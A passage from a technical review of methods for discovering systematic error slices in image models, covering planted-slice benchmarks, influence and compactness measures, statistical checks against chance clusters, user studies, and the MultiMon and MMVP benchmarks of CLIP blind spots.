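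*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain et al., 2022), which Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) review in *HiBug2*, used linear classifiers in CLIP's embedding space instead of a mixture model. Each classifier learns a vector w whose dot product with an image's embedding, w · z, tends to be high for images that the original model gets wrong and low for those it gets right. The direction of w ranks the images of a class from the most typical success to the most typical failure. Phrases whose embeddings point the same way can describe the failures.

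A single direction works best when a class fails in only one way. Suppose the successes lie around (0, 0), the misclassified photos of dogs at night around (1, 0) and those of dogs in costumes around (0, 1). The direction that separates the successes from both kinds of failure points towards (1, 1), halfway between the two, and the phrase closest to that direction may describe neither. A mixture model can put each kind of failure in its own slice.

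*CASPER* (2026) describes a later method, LADDER, that again uses the classifier's own features and maps them into a space shared with text. For each class, LADDER subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones to get a direction in this space. Sentences that match the direction suggest attributes that the misclassified images lack, and images without those attributes form a candidate slice.

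### An experiment with planted slices

To measure success, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed to know which slices existed, so they created three kinds themselves, using datasets with detailed annotations. The datasets contained photographs from ImageNet and the celebrity collection CelebA, chest X-rays, and recordings of brain activity.

| Kind of slice | How they created it | Example of the problem |
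|---|---|---|
| Rare | Reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class | Few photographs taken at night |
| Correlation | Sampled the data so that the label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another property | Collapsed lungs that usually come with a chest drain |
| Noisy label | Gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass | A labelling rule that fails on images from one scanner |

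They trained a separate classifier on each resulting dataset and kept the setting if the classifier's accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the planted slice. This left 1,235 settings, 984 of them with photographs. Their main score was precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the planted one.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. On photographs, Domino's first choice of phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice, which is impressive given that it chose from thousands of phrases. Still, it missed nearly two-thirds of the planted slices, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier has no blind spots.

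Some of the misses may be cases where a method found a systematic failure other than the planted one, since a trained classifier can have both. To avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also generated artificial predictions, with low accuracy inside the planted slice and random errors elsewhere. Precision was often higher on these predictions.

The simplest baseline, which only sorts images by their true and predicted labels, beat Domino's mixture model on the correlation slices. If a model relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will lack drains. A list of the missed cases is then already a fairly good slice, and an embedding adds little. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the mixture model reached a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, which came next. All of the embedding-based methods in this comparison received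 the same CLIP-type embeddings, so the difference came from the grouping algorithm.

FACTS (2023), by Yenamandra and colleagues, focuses on correlations. According to Chen and colleagues, it first amplifies the classifier's reliance on particular features and then clusters the failures in CLIP's space. The amplification should make the slices easier to find. For example, a classifier that relies a little on drains might miss 30% of the patients without one, but nearly all of them after amplification. A researcher would still need to check how badly the original classifier does on the slice.

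### What an outside encoder adds

To compare encoders, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's mixture model and changed only the embeddings. For trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP and BiT, a pretrained image network that uses no text, each scored nearly 15 points higher in precision-at-10 than the classifier's own activations. With artificial predictions, CLIP reached 0.570 and BiT was 9 points lower. An outside encoder clearly helped in this experiment, but the evidence that captions helped find slices is mixed. To describe the slices, Domino needs an encoder that embeds images and text in the same space.

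The comparison probably overstates the benefit of using embeddings from a separate model. The classifiers were small networks trained from random weights for at most ten passes through the data, while CLIP had learned from a far larger dataset. CLIP's embeddings may have worked better simply because CLIP was a better encoder. The gap might be much smaller for a classifier built on strong pretrained features.

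The outside encoder's advantage was much smaller on correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier relying on a property must represent it, so its own features are likely to separate images with the property from those without it. This supports the earlier point that an outside encoder helps most when the classifier has discarded the relevant property.

Because Domino uses an outside encoder, it needs only the images, labels and predictions, so a researcher can examine a model available only through a commercial interface. But the encoder must suit the images. CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as chest X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained new encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. With artificial predictions, the best of the new encoders reached 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT.

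The main drawback of grouping errors in another model's embedding space, such as CLIP's, is that the embeddings don't show how the classifier reached its answer. CLIP may place two misclassified night scenes side by side even if the classifier failed on one because of the darkness and on the other because of a wrong label in its training data. The group would look coherent, but no single fix would correct both errors.

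### Grouping errors by their cause

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by changing what counts as a coherent slice. They required the errors in a slice to have the same cause, and they looked for the cause in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image z would change if one removed a training image z′ and trained the model again:

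I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes with the model's weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Two test images have similar explanations if the same training images influence them in the same way. Listing these influences would take one entry per training image, so Wang and colleagues compute a much shorter vector μ for each image, chosen so that μ(z′) · μ(z) approximates the influence. They then group the test images' vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

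The mathematics is easiest to follow when only the classifier's last layer counts. The similarity of two images is then roughly

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, p contains the predicted probabilities and x contains the features that enter the last layer. Take a dog that the classifier considers 80% likely to be a cat. With the classes in the order dog, cat, its y − p is (0.8, −0.8). Another dog with the same prediction gives a first factor of 1.28. A dog that the classifier correctly considers 90% likely to be a dog gives 0.16, and a cat that it considers 80% likely to be a dog gives −1.28. Images with similar features therefore tend to fall into different groups if their errors differ. Domino gets a similar effect by tuning γ, whereas here it follows from the definition of influence.

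The features x are still the classifier's own, so this simplified version shares the limits of GEORGE and Spotlight. The full method can also use gradients from earlier layers, which may retain information that the last layer has lost. Unlike Domino, it requires access to the model's weights and training data. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on a benchmark derived from Domino's settings and on Plumb and colleagues' synthetic test.

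They also offer a version for users who don't know how many slices to expect. The user sets a rule, such as at least 50 images with accuracy below 60%, and the method splits groups until they meet the rule or become too small. This is probably closer to what an engineer wants than a fixed number of clusters, most of which may contain no problem.

### Measuring coherence without labels

Domino's experiment could test only for slices that someone had already annotated. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of coherence that needs no annotations in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They embed all the images with CLIP and link each image to its k nearest neighbours. The compactness of a slice is

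MC = (1/|S|) · Σᵢ,ⱼ qᵢⱼ

where the sum covers all pairs of images in the slice, |S| is the number of images in it, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the k nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The measure is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are in the slice with it. If k is 10 and all ten neighbours of every image are in the slice, compactness is 10.

Yu and colleagues argue that compactness captures meaning better than variance, which measures how far embeddings lie from their average. In CelebA, blond men had a higher variance than blond people overall (39.6 against 36.2), although they are the narrower group. Compactness rose every time they moved from a broader group to a narrower one.

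That check is weaker than it looks, because they drew 150 images from each group before computing the measure. Suppose one group has 1,500 images and another has 15,000, and that in both groups eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours belong to the same group. A draw of 150 includes a tenth of the smaller group and a hundredth of the larger one. The expected compactness is therefore 0.8 for the smaller group and 0.08 for the larger, although the two are equally coherent. Narrower groups are smaller, so size alone may explain part of the rise.

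The measure is on firmer ground when it compares slices of equal size from the same dataset, and that is how Yu and colleagues use it to compare methods. They also built a search method, MCSD, that maximises compactness and loss together. It gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

max Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ,ⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

where n is the number of images, α is the largest share of them that the slice may contain, and λ sets the importance of coherence. An image with a low loss can enter the slice if many of its neighbours are there, and an isolated image with a high loss may stay out.

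MCSD maximises compactness, so it will score well on that measure, and planted slices are a more informative test. Yu and colleagues ran four methods, including PlaneSpot by Plumb and colleagues, on 886 public settings from Domino's benchmark. MCSD had the highest precision-at-10 for every kind of slice.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
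| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

On unaltered datasets, MCSD found slices with fairly obvious themes. A hair-colour classifier was 76.4% accurate on blond people but 33.8% accurate on MCSD's slice, and a random sample from the slice showed only men. Spotlight found a slice with even lower accuracy, 26.3%, but it was less compact. Among chest X-rays of healthy patients, where overall accuracy was 91.0%, MCSD found a slice with 63.3% accuracy whose sampled images all came from the left side. Because the method needs only a loss for each image, Yu and colleagues could also apply it to a detector for driving scenes. The slices it found for pedestrians and for traffic lights both showed night scenes.

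### Naming the attributes first

All of these methods form groups in a vector space, most of them before anyone knows what the groups show. Chen and colleagues object that CLIP's space mixes many properties together, so a cluster may not correspond to any property that matters for the task. Their method, HiBug2, chooses attributes first and then groups images by them. A multimodal GPT model proposes attributes, such as pose, background clutter and lighting, and possible values for each. To find attributes that suit the dataset, the method shows the model pairs of images and asks how they differ. The model then labels every image, and each slice is a combination of values, such as white bears that are not holding anything.

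The number of combinations grows very quickly, but adding a condition never makes a slice larger. HiBug2 therefore starts with single values and adds one condition at a time, dropping any combination with fewer than ten images and any longer combinations built from it. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than checking every possibility. HiBug2 reports a slice if its accuracy is at least 20 points below average, and drops a slice if its accuracy is higher than that of the broader slice it came from.

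HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18 classifier on five kinds of bear. That count is a poor guide to how many separate problems the classifier has, because the slices overlap heavily. With 20 attributes, for example, every image belongs to 1,140 combinations of three. Some slices may also arise by chance. If a classifier is 78% accurate overall and no less accurate on a particular kind of image, it still has about a 5% chance of getting five or fewer right in a slice of ten such images, which is enough for the slice to count as an error slice.

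The repair experiment gives better evidence that the slices are useful. Chen and colleagues used the worst slices to choose 500 extra training images for the bear classifier. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images, so more than half of the gain came from having more data. The targeted images made a larger difference for an object detector, raising its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.651 to 0.683, while random images raised it only to 0.655.

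Named attributes also let researchers compare failures across models. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by only 31% among three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that detectors fail mostly because some scenes are inherently hard, and that the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. This matches the distinction Sohoni and colleagues drew between hard and rare subclasses.

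HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the test set may lack, which clustering can't do. It either replaces one value in a known error slice with a similar value or prompts GPT for combinations likely to cause errors. Bear-classification accuracy was 7.6% below average on slices from the first method and 18.4% below average on slices from the second. But HiBug2 depends on GPT to propose the right attribute and label it correctly, whereas clustering can group images by a property that nobody has named.

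### Errors of object detectors

An embedding of a whole photograph can't distinguish two objects in it, so most of these methods suit classifiers better than object detectors. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) instead embedded each detection separately. They cropped the detected object and a surrounding region twice the size, embedded both with the image encoder of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, and joined the two vectors. The surroundings often explain the error. In one case, a car detector responded to three barrels, and the wider crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar.

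The method clusters only the errors (false alarms and missed objects), then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster to calculate precision and recall. For a car detector with 395 errors, it found 13 slices, including airport scenes and scenes with motorcycles. Precision in the motorcycle slice was 0.12, so nearly nine in ten detections there were false alarms. Precision and recall depend on which correct detections count as nearby.

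Users can also test an idea by describing a slice in words. One engineer suspected that snow caused failures and found a slice with a recall of 0.27. The reported counts imply that the slice contained only 11 cars, of which the detector found three. That is too few to establish that snow causes failures, but it is a reason to collect more snowy photographs.

Yan and colleagues used eight slices to improve a person detector. They retrieved training images similar to those in the slices, gave them extra weight, and trained the detector for one more epoch. Mean average precision rose from 0.754 to about 0.788, while another epoch on the original data lowered it to 0.727. They measured this on the same validation images where they had found the slices, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

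VISLIX uses language models to explain each slice, and the explanations can be wrong even when the slice is useful. For one group of errors by a dog detector, the explanation was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that towels and pillows were covering the dogs. The individual explanations were mostly sound, and a language model seems to have introduced the mistake when it summarised them.

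### Hypotheses and concepts

More recent methods continue the move from anonymous clusters towards groups that people can describe in words. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for detection and segmentation, starts with hypotheses about what might cause errors, such as a relation between objects. The hypotheses come from a language model and evidence from the images. A vision-language model finds the matching cases, and a statistical test checks whether errors follow the proposed pattern, a safeguard that a long list of low-accuracy slices lacks. The paper also includes a benchmark of slices that experts defined from real detection and segmentation failures rather than planted ones.

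*CB-SLICE* (2026) proposes another method based on named concepts, and its experiments show how hard it has become to compare the two approaches. HiBug2 normally gets its attributes from a GPT model, but here it received the true concept labels. It also had to search across all classes together, because its slices within single classes were too small for precision-at-10 to mean much. Domino received descriptions built from CB-SLICE's own list of concepts. These changes made the comparison fairer, but they also left untested whether HiBug2 can find the right attributes itself.

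## Tests of whether discovered error groups are real, 2022 to 2026

A slice discovery method returns a group of images on which the model often fails, and a person then has to decide what the group means. The group can be misleading because its high error rate arose by chance, or because nobody can say what its images share. Even a description that fits every image in the group may not describe where the model usually fails. If a detector misses twenty stop signs in snow but finds most other snowy stop signs, it doesn't generally fail in snow.

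A slice is a set of images, whereas a hypothesis is a claim in words that the model does worse on some kind of image. Only new images of that kind can confirm the hypothesis.

### Errors that cluster by chance

Suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of getting any image wrong, whatever the image shows. A researcher divides 5,000 test images at random into 100 clusters of 50. The average cluster has 2.5 errors, and the probability that a cluster has exactly e errors is

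P(e) = C(50, e) · 0.05ᵉ · 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵉ

where C(50, e) is the number of ways to choose e images from 50. The probabilities for seven or more errors add up to 1.2%. About one of the 100 clusters should therefore show an error rate of 14% or more, nearly three times the average, although nothing is wrong with it. The chance of at least one such cluster is 69%.

A stricter threshold removes these false alarms but also misses real problems. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the researcher would have to ignore every cluster with fewer than ten errors. A cluster with a true error rate of 14% reaches that threshold only 15% of the time.

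The problem is worse for methods such as Spotlight and Domino, which use the errors themselves to group images. They can group errors that just happen to lie near each other, so the formula above understates how often a group with a high error rate arises by chance.

### SpotCheck and PlaneSpot

Nobody has a complete list of a model's blind spots on real photographs, so a chance group of errors is hard to tell from an unnoticed blind spot. Plumb and colleagues created such a list by planting the blind spots themselves. Their test, SpotCheck, generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in six to eight features such as colour, texture and background. A network learns to tell whether a picture contains a square. Each blind spot is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a striped blue square with text on a speckled background.

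SpotCheck plants a blind spot by mislabeling every training image that falls in it, while keeping the test labels correct. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and close to 0% accurate inside them, which left little room for other systematic failures.

Milder methods of planting blind spots rarely worked. Mislabeling a random 30% of the pictures in each blind spot led only 5 of 50 networks to learn all the intended blind spots. Leaving the pictures out of training failed in all 50 attempts. Planted blind spots are therefore probably much more extreme than most natural ones, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds behave alike.

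PlaneSpot, a discovery method from the same paper, compresses the classifier's last hidden layer to two coordinates with scvis, a tool biologists use to identify cell types. It adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate with a small weight, then fits a mixture of Gaussians and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors among 40 images scores 10, while one with five errors among five images scores 5, so very small clusters don't dominate the list.

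In SpotCheck, a returned group counts as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images belong to that blind spot. A method discovers a blind spot if the groups that count as part of it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots that a method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no blind spot. Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Spotlight, Domino and Barlow, an earlier decision-tree method.

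| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The low false discovery rates are weak evidence about chance errors in ordinary use, because the networks got only about 1% of the pictures outside the blind spots wrong. At that rate, a random cluster of 50 pictures would have seven or more errors less than once in a million times. The false discovery rates also exclude the settings in which a method discovered nothing.

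For the last column, Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" in classifiers trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%, but even the best method discovered fewer than half of the blind spots. They could not calculate a false discovery rate because a group that matches no planted blind spot may be a real one that they did not plant.

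### What makes the methods fail

Every method discovered a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had three of them instead of one. This is a concern because Domino's benchmark, which many later papers use, plants only one slice in each classifier. On the synthetic images, all the methods except Spotlight also did worse on more specific blind spots, which contain fewer images. All of them did poorly when a blind spot's definition included the square's position in the image. Domino and Barlow, which use another network's embeddings, were more sensitive to the choice of features than the two methods that use the classifier's own embeddings.

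Many of PlaneSpot's failures came from merging separate blind spots. On average, 57% of the images in the blind spots it missed lay in groups that combined several blind spots. A person would struggle to say what the images in such a group share, even though the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong. Plumb and colleagues inspected ten of the worst cases. In eight, the blind spots were visibly separate on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the fault lay with the clustering algorithm rather than the embedding.

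The methods' results also depend on settings that are hard to choose without already knowing the true blind spots. In the tuning experiments, Spotlight found 88% of the blind spots with a minimum group size of 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half as many with 0.5% or 4%.

The methods rank differently on different benchmarks. PlaneSpot came first in both of Plumb and colleagues' tests but last when Yu and colleagues compared four methods on Domino's planted slices. Wang and colleagues tested their own method against PlaneSpot on a version of SpotCheck with only four varying features. A method's scores can also vary widely on the same dataset. In Waterbirds, land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, so classifiers tend to fail on the exceptions. *GH-ESD* lists a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while *CB-SLICE* reports 0.53 to 0.72 with different classifiers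 and settings.

Precision-at-10 can also make a slice look more uniform than it is, because it covers only the ten highest-ranked images. For an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds, *CB-SLICE* found that 53% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slices belonged to the known problem groups, compared with only 5% of all images in those slices.

### Whether people draw correct conclusions

Plumb and colleagues suggested a test that needs no list of blind spots. People describe where the model fails, and researchers then measure the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description. The same four researchers ran this test in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). They compared Domino and PlaneSpot with a baseline of randomly chosen errors, which simulates an engineer scrolling through a model's mistakes.

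The model was a network trained to detect objects in COCO photographs, and it had no planted errors. The researchers chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from the baseline, 60 in total. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning or computer vision each saw 12 slices, without knowing which algorithm had produced which. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, wrote one description that fitted as many as possible, and marked the images it fitted. Three students saw each slice, so the study collected 180 descriptions.

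To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing the algorithm or the model's errors. They dropped 44 hypotheses with fewer than 15 matches. They counted a remaining hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching photographs than on the 100 photographs closest to the object's name in CLIP's space.

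By this standard, 70 of the 136 remaining hypotheses (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, but only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers had developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino. The result for random errors shows that people can form some correct hypotheses without an algorithm, perhaps because it is easy to guess that a distant or partly hidden object will be hard to detect.

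Students found the two algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. For the algorithms' slices, the rank correlation between the number of images fitted and correctness was 0.06, and descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. This is probably because the algorithms look for errors and so return an unrepresentative sample of a group, as in the earlier example of the misclassified zebras with people.

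Students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. For one PlaneSpot slice, all three wrote a version of "broccoli on pizza". Disagreement may have been more common than this, because descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators matched them. Of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent, 22 were matched by only one annotator.

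### How the check affects the result

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers find the new images. CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. If it were 60% accurate on images that match a hypothesis, that would be 28 points worse than the first figure but 2 points better than the second, so whether the hypothesis counted as correct could depend on which figure was used for comparison.

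Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis with all photographs of the object as the comparison. They also tried a search that ranked images by how much better they matched the hypothesis than they matched the object's name. This search found more images that fitted the descriptions, but the model did worse on them, which made more hypotheses look correct.

| Search for matching images | Comparison images | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All hypotheses |
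|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the hypothesis | 100 closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the hypothesis | All photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Closer to the hypothesis than to the object's name | All photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Domino came first each time, which is fairly good evidence that it helps people with this kind of task. The absolute rates are much less certain. Some samples were small. If a model is 80% accurate on a group, its accuracy on 15 images from that group will be 60% or lower about 6% of the time, so a few false hypotheses could have passed by chance. Results might also differ for specialists, such as doctors looking at X-rays, who know more about what their images show.

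### Better coherence and automatic descriptions

Several later methods try to make slices more coherent, including Yu and colleagues' method, which uses their compactness measure. The user study suggests that coherence alone is the wrong goal. It did not test compactness directly, because it measured coherence by how many images fitted a description, not by distances in an embedding space. Yu and colleagues' search method may avoid part of the problem, because it can add correctly classified neighbours to a slice, bringing the slice's accuracy closer to that of the whole group. They tested it on planted slices and examples but did not check people's hypotheses on new images.

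*CB-SLICE* ranks its slices to set aside noisy ones. A slice scores higher if its images receive the same wrong label and lie close together, and lower if it is very small. Because the method builds slices only from errors, a slice does not show how often the model gets similar images right.

User studies have also tended not to measure correctness. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners whether they preferred HiBug2 or its predecessor, HiBug, for finding a bear classifier's errors. The participants judged coherence, the range of attributes, usefulness for debugging and the experience of using the tool. They could have preferred a tool even if it led them to false conclusions.

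Automatic descriptions avoid disagreement between people, but they can also be wrong. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine-written descriptions were often nonsensical. In one example from *CB-SLICE*, a face classifier mistook a group of women for men. A captioning method called Bias-to-Text produced "native" as an explanation, and Domino's phrase matching produced "man".

*CB-SLICE* examines a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named properties and then uses only those properties to predict the class. Changing one predicted property shows how much that property affects the predicted class. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so "land birds on water" was too broad a description of its failures. In one slice, *CB-SLICE* found that the model had wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, a property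 that belongs to water birds in about 94% of cases. Together with a lake in the background, this mistake pushed the model towards the wrong class.

These explanations come from the model's own calculation, so they are more trustworthy than captions from an unrelated network, but the method needs a concept bottleneck model and training images with reliable labels for every concept. For slices that match no known problem, the paper offers only examples as evidence.

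### Testing hypotheses against chance

*GH-ESD* addresses chance more directly by testing each hypothesis statistically. A vision-language model scores every object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a hypothesis, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". If the hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as the score rises.

The method takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and fits a line to the errors at each position of a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. In one test, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors did not rise consistently with the score. But chance patterns could still pass, because the method uses the steepest of many lines and a window can contain as few as five objects.

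Another version uses a rank correlation, together with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many hypotheses at once. At a 5% level, this correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ 0.05 · k / m

It then accepts the first k hypotheses. If the tests are valid and independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false. In the earlier example with 100 random clusters, the cluster with seven errors has a p-value of 0.012. If that were the smallest p-value, the threshold would be 0.0005, so the correction would reject the cluster. The correction doesn't help if a method used the same errors to form the clusters, because the p-values are then too small.

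*GH-ESD* built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images to test its method. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 error slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. The slope test improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 3.7% over a simple error-rate threshold. The rank correlation did about as well as the slope test (0.78 and 0.77).

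That gain is small, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether a method guards against chance clusters. It replaces every wrong prediction outside the expert slices with the right answer, which makes scoring cleaner but also removes the scattered errors that produce such clusters.

On the same benchmark, 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses were relevant to an expert slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 attribute combinations. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the relevance. It had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have rated them too favourably.

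In a more practical test, the researchers tried to repair the error by retraining a detector on COCO with more weight on images that matched the hypothesis about partly hidden bicycles. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images. The comparison doesn't include extra weight on randomly chosen bicycles, so some of the gain may come from the weighting method itself.

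Finding a known slice also doesn't guarantee that retraining with it will usefully repair the model. On CelebA, *GH-ESD* reports a precision-at-10 of 0.90 for both Domino and FACTS, but after retraining with their slices, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% for Domino and 60.0% for FACTS.

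## Finding what one encoder confuses and another separates, 2023 to 2026

Slice discovery starts from a list of a model's errors, so somebody must first label the test images. Searching for inputs that one encoder confuses and a reference encoder separates requires no labels, only an embedding of each input from each encoder.

### Sentences that CLIP treats as the same

The method began with text. Many text-to-image systems first pass the prompt through CLIP's text encoder. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) reasoned that if two prompts with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong. They call this erroneous agreement, and they could search for it by comparing the prompts' embeddings, without generating any images.

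MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It discards pairs whose embeddings from a reference encoder, DistilRoBERTa, have a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Of the rest, it keeps the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity. A language model such as GPT-4 then describes the general patterns in these pairs. One pattern was that CLIP ignores quantifiers, so descriptions of a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many books get similar embeddings. Finally, GPT-4 writes new pairs from each description, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

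With GPT-4, MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation, spatial relationships and differences in number. Tong and colleagues generated 82 new pairs per pattern and counted a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88, a level at which the resulting images tend to look the same. For 12 of the 14 patterns, at least half the pairs succeeded. When the language models had to name patterns without seeing the 150 pairs, they found only 2 of the 14, with an average success rate of 29.3%. Most of the findings therefore came from the search rather than from what GPT-4 already knew about CLIP's weaknesses.

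The success rate, however, relies on GPT-4 to write pairs that differ in meaning, because two sentences with the same meaning would also have a high CLIP similarity. A manual check of generated images is better evidence. Across five image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 5.1, Tong and colleagues found errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline.

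The patterns found also depended on which sentences were searched. Only captions from COCO revealed that CLIP confuses events at different times, and only SNLI, another collection of sentences, revealed the confusion about numbers. If a pattern is missing from the list, the collection may have had no good examples of it.

### CLIP-blind pairs and the MMVP benchmark

*Eyes Wide Shut?*, which has the same first author, applied this idea to CLIP's image encoder to look for blind spots in vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Most open-source ones used CLIP to encode images, so any visual information CLIP lost might be unavailable to the rest of the system.

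The researchers embedded images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, with large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then inspected pairs by hand, identified a visible difference in each and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

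A model sees one image at a time, in a fresh conversation, and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing between two options therefore scores ½ × ½, or 25%, on average. A model that answers "left" for every dog gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, so a score well below 25% is a sign that the model tends to give both images the same answer.

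Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which means they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. The models were scored on pairs, and both answers had to be correct. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, scored 38.7%. It and Google's Gemini were the only models tested that beat guessing. LLaVA-1.5, an open-source model that uses CLIP, scored 24.7%, and its predecessor LLaVA scored 5.5% or 6.0%, depending on the image resolution. These scores date from late 2023, so they don't show how current systems would do.

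LLaVA's very low score has two possible explanations. CLIP may give the language model inputs that are too similar to tell the two images apart. Or the inputs may differ enough, but the language model may not use them and may instead give the answer to which it assigns a higher probability. Both would produce the same answer for both images, so the benchmark can't show which explanation is correct.

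The researchers checked whether the order or labels of the options mattered. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the two options and 37.3% when they replaced the letters (a) and (b) with numbers. They concluded that the problem lay in vision and not in the language model. But these checks only rule out a preference for one position or label. A language model biased towards describing butterflies as having open wings would still choose "open" after either change.

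### Nine visual patterns

The researchers used GPT-4 to read the benchmark's questions and sort the differences into nine visual patterns. To test CLIP without a language model attached, they built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs of images for each pattern. Each image has a short description, and a model gets credit for a pair if it matches both descriptions to the right images. They tested ten CLIP-type models, the largest with about 5 billion parameters. The scores below, for five of them, are the number of pairs matched correctly out of 15.

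| Visual pattern | OpenAI CLIP, 224 pixels | OpenAI CLIP, 336 pixels | SigLIP, 224 pixels | DFN, 224 pixels | EVA02, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| State and condition | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
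| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Text | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

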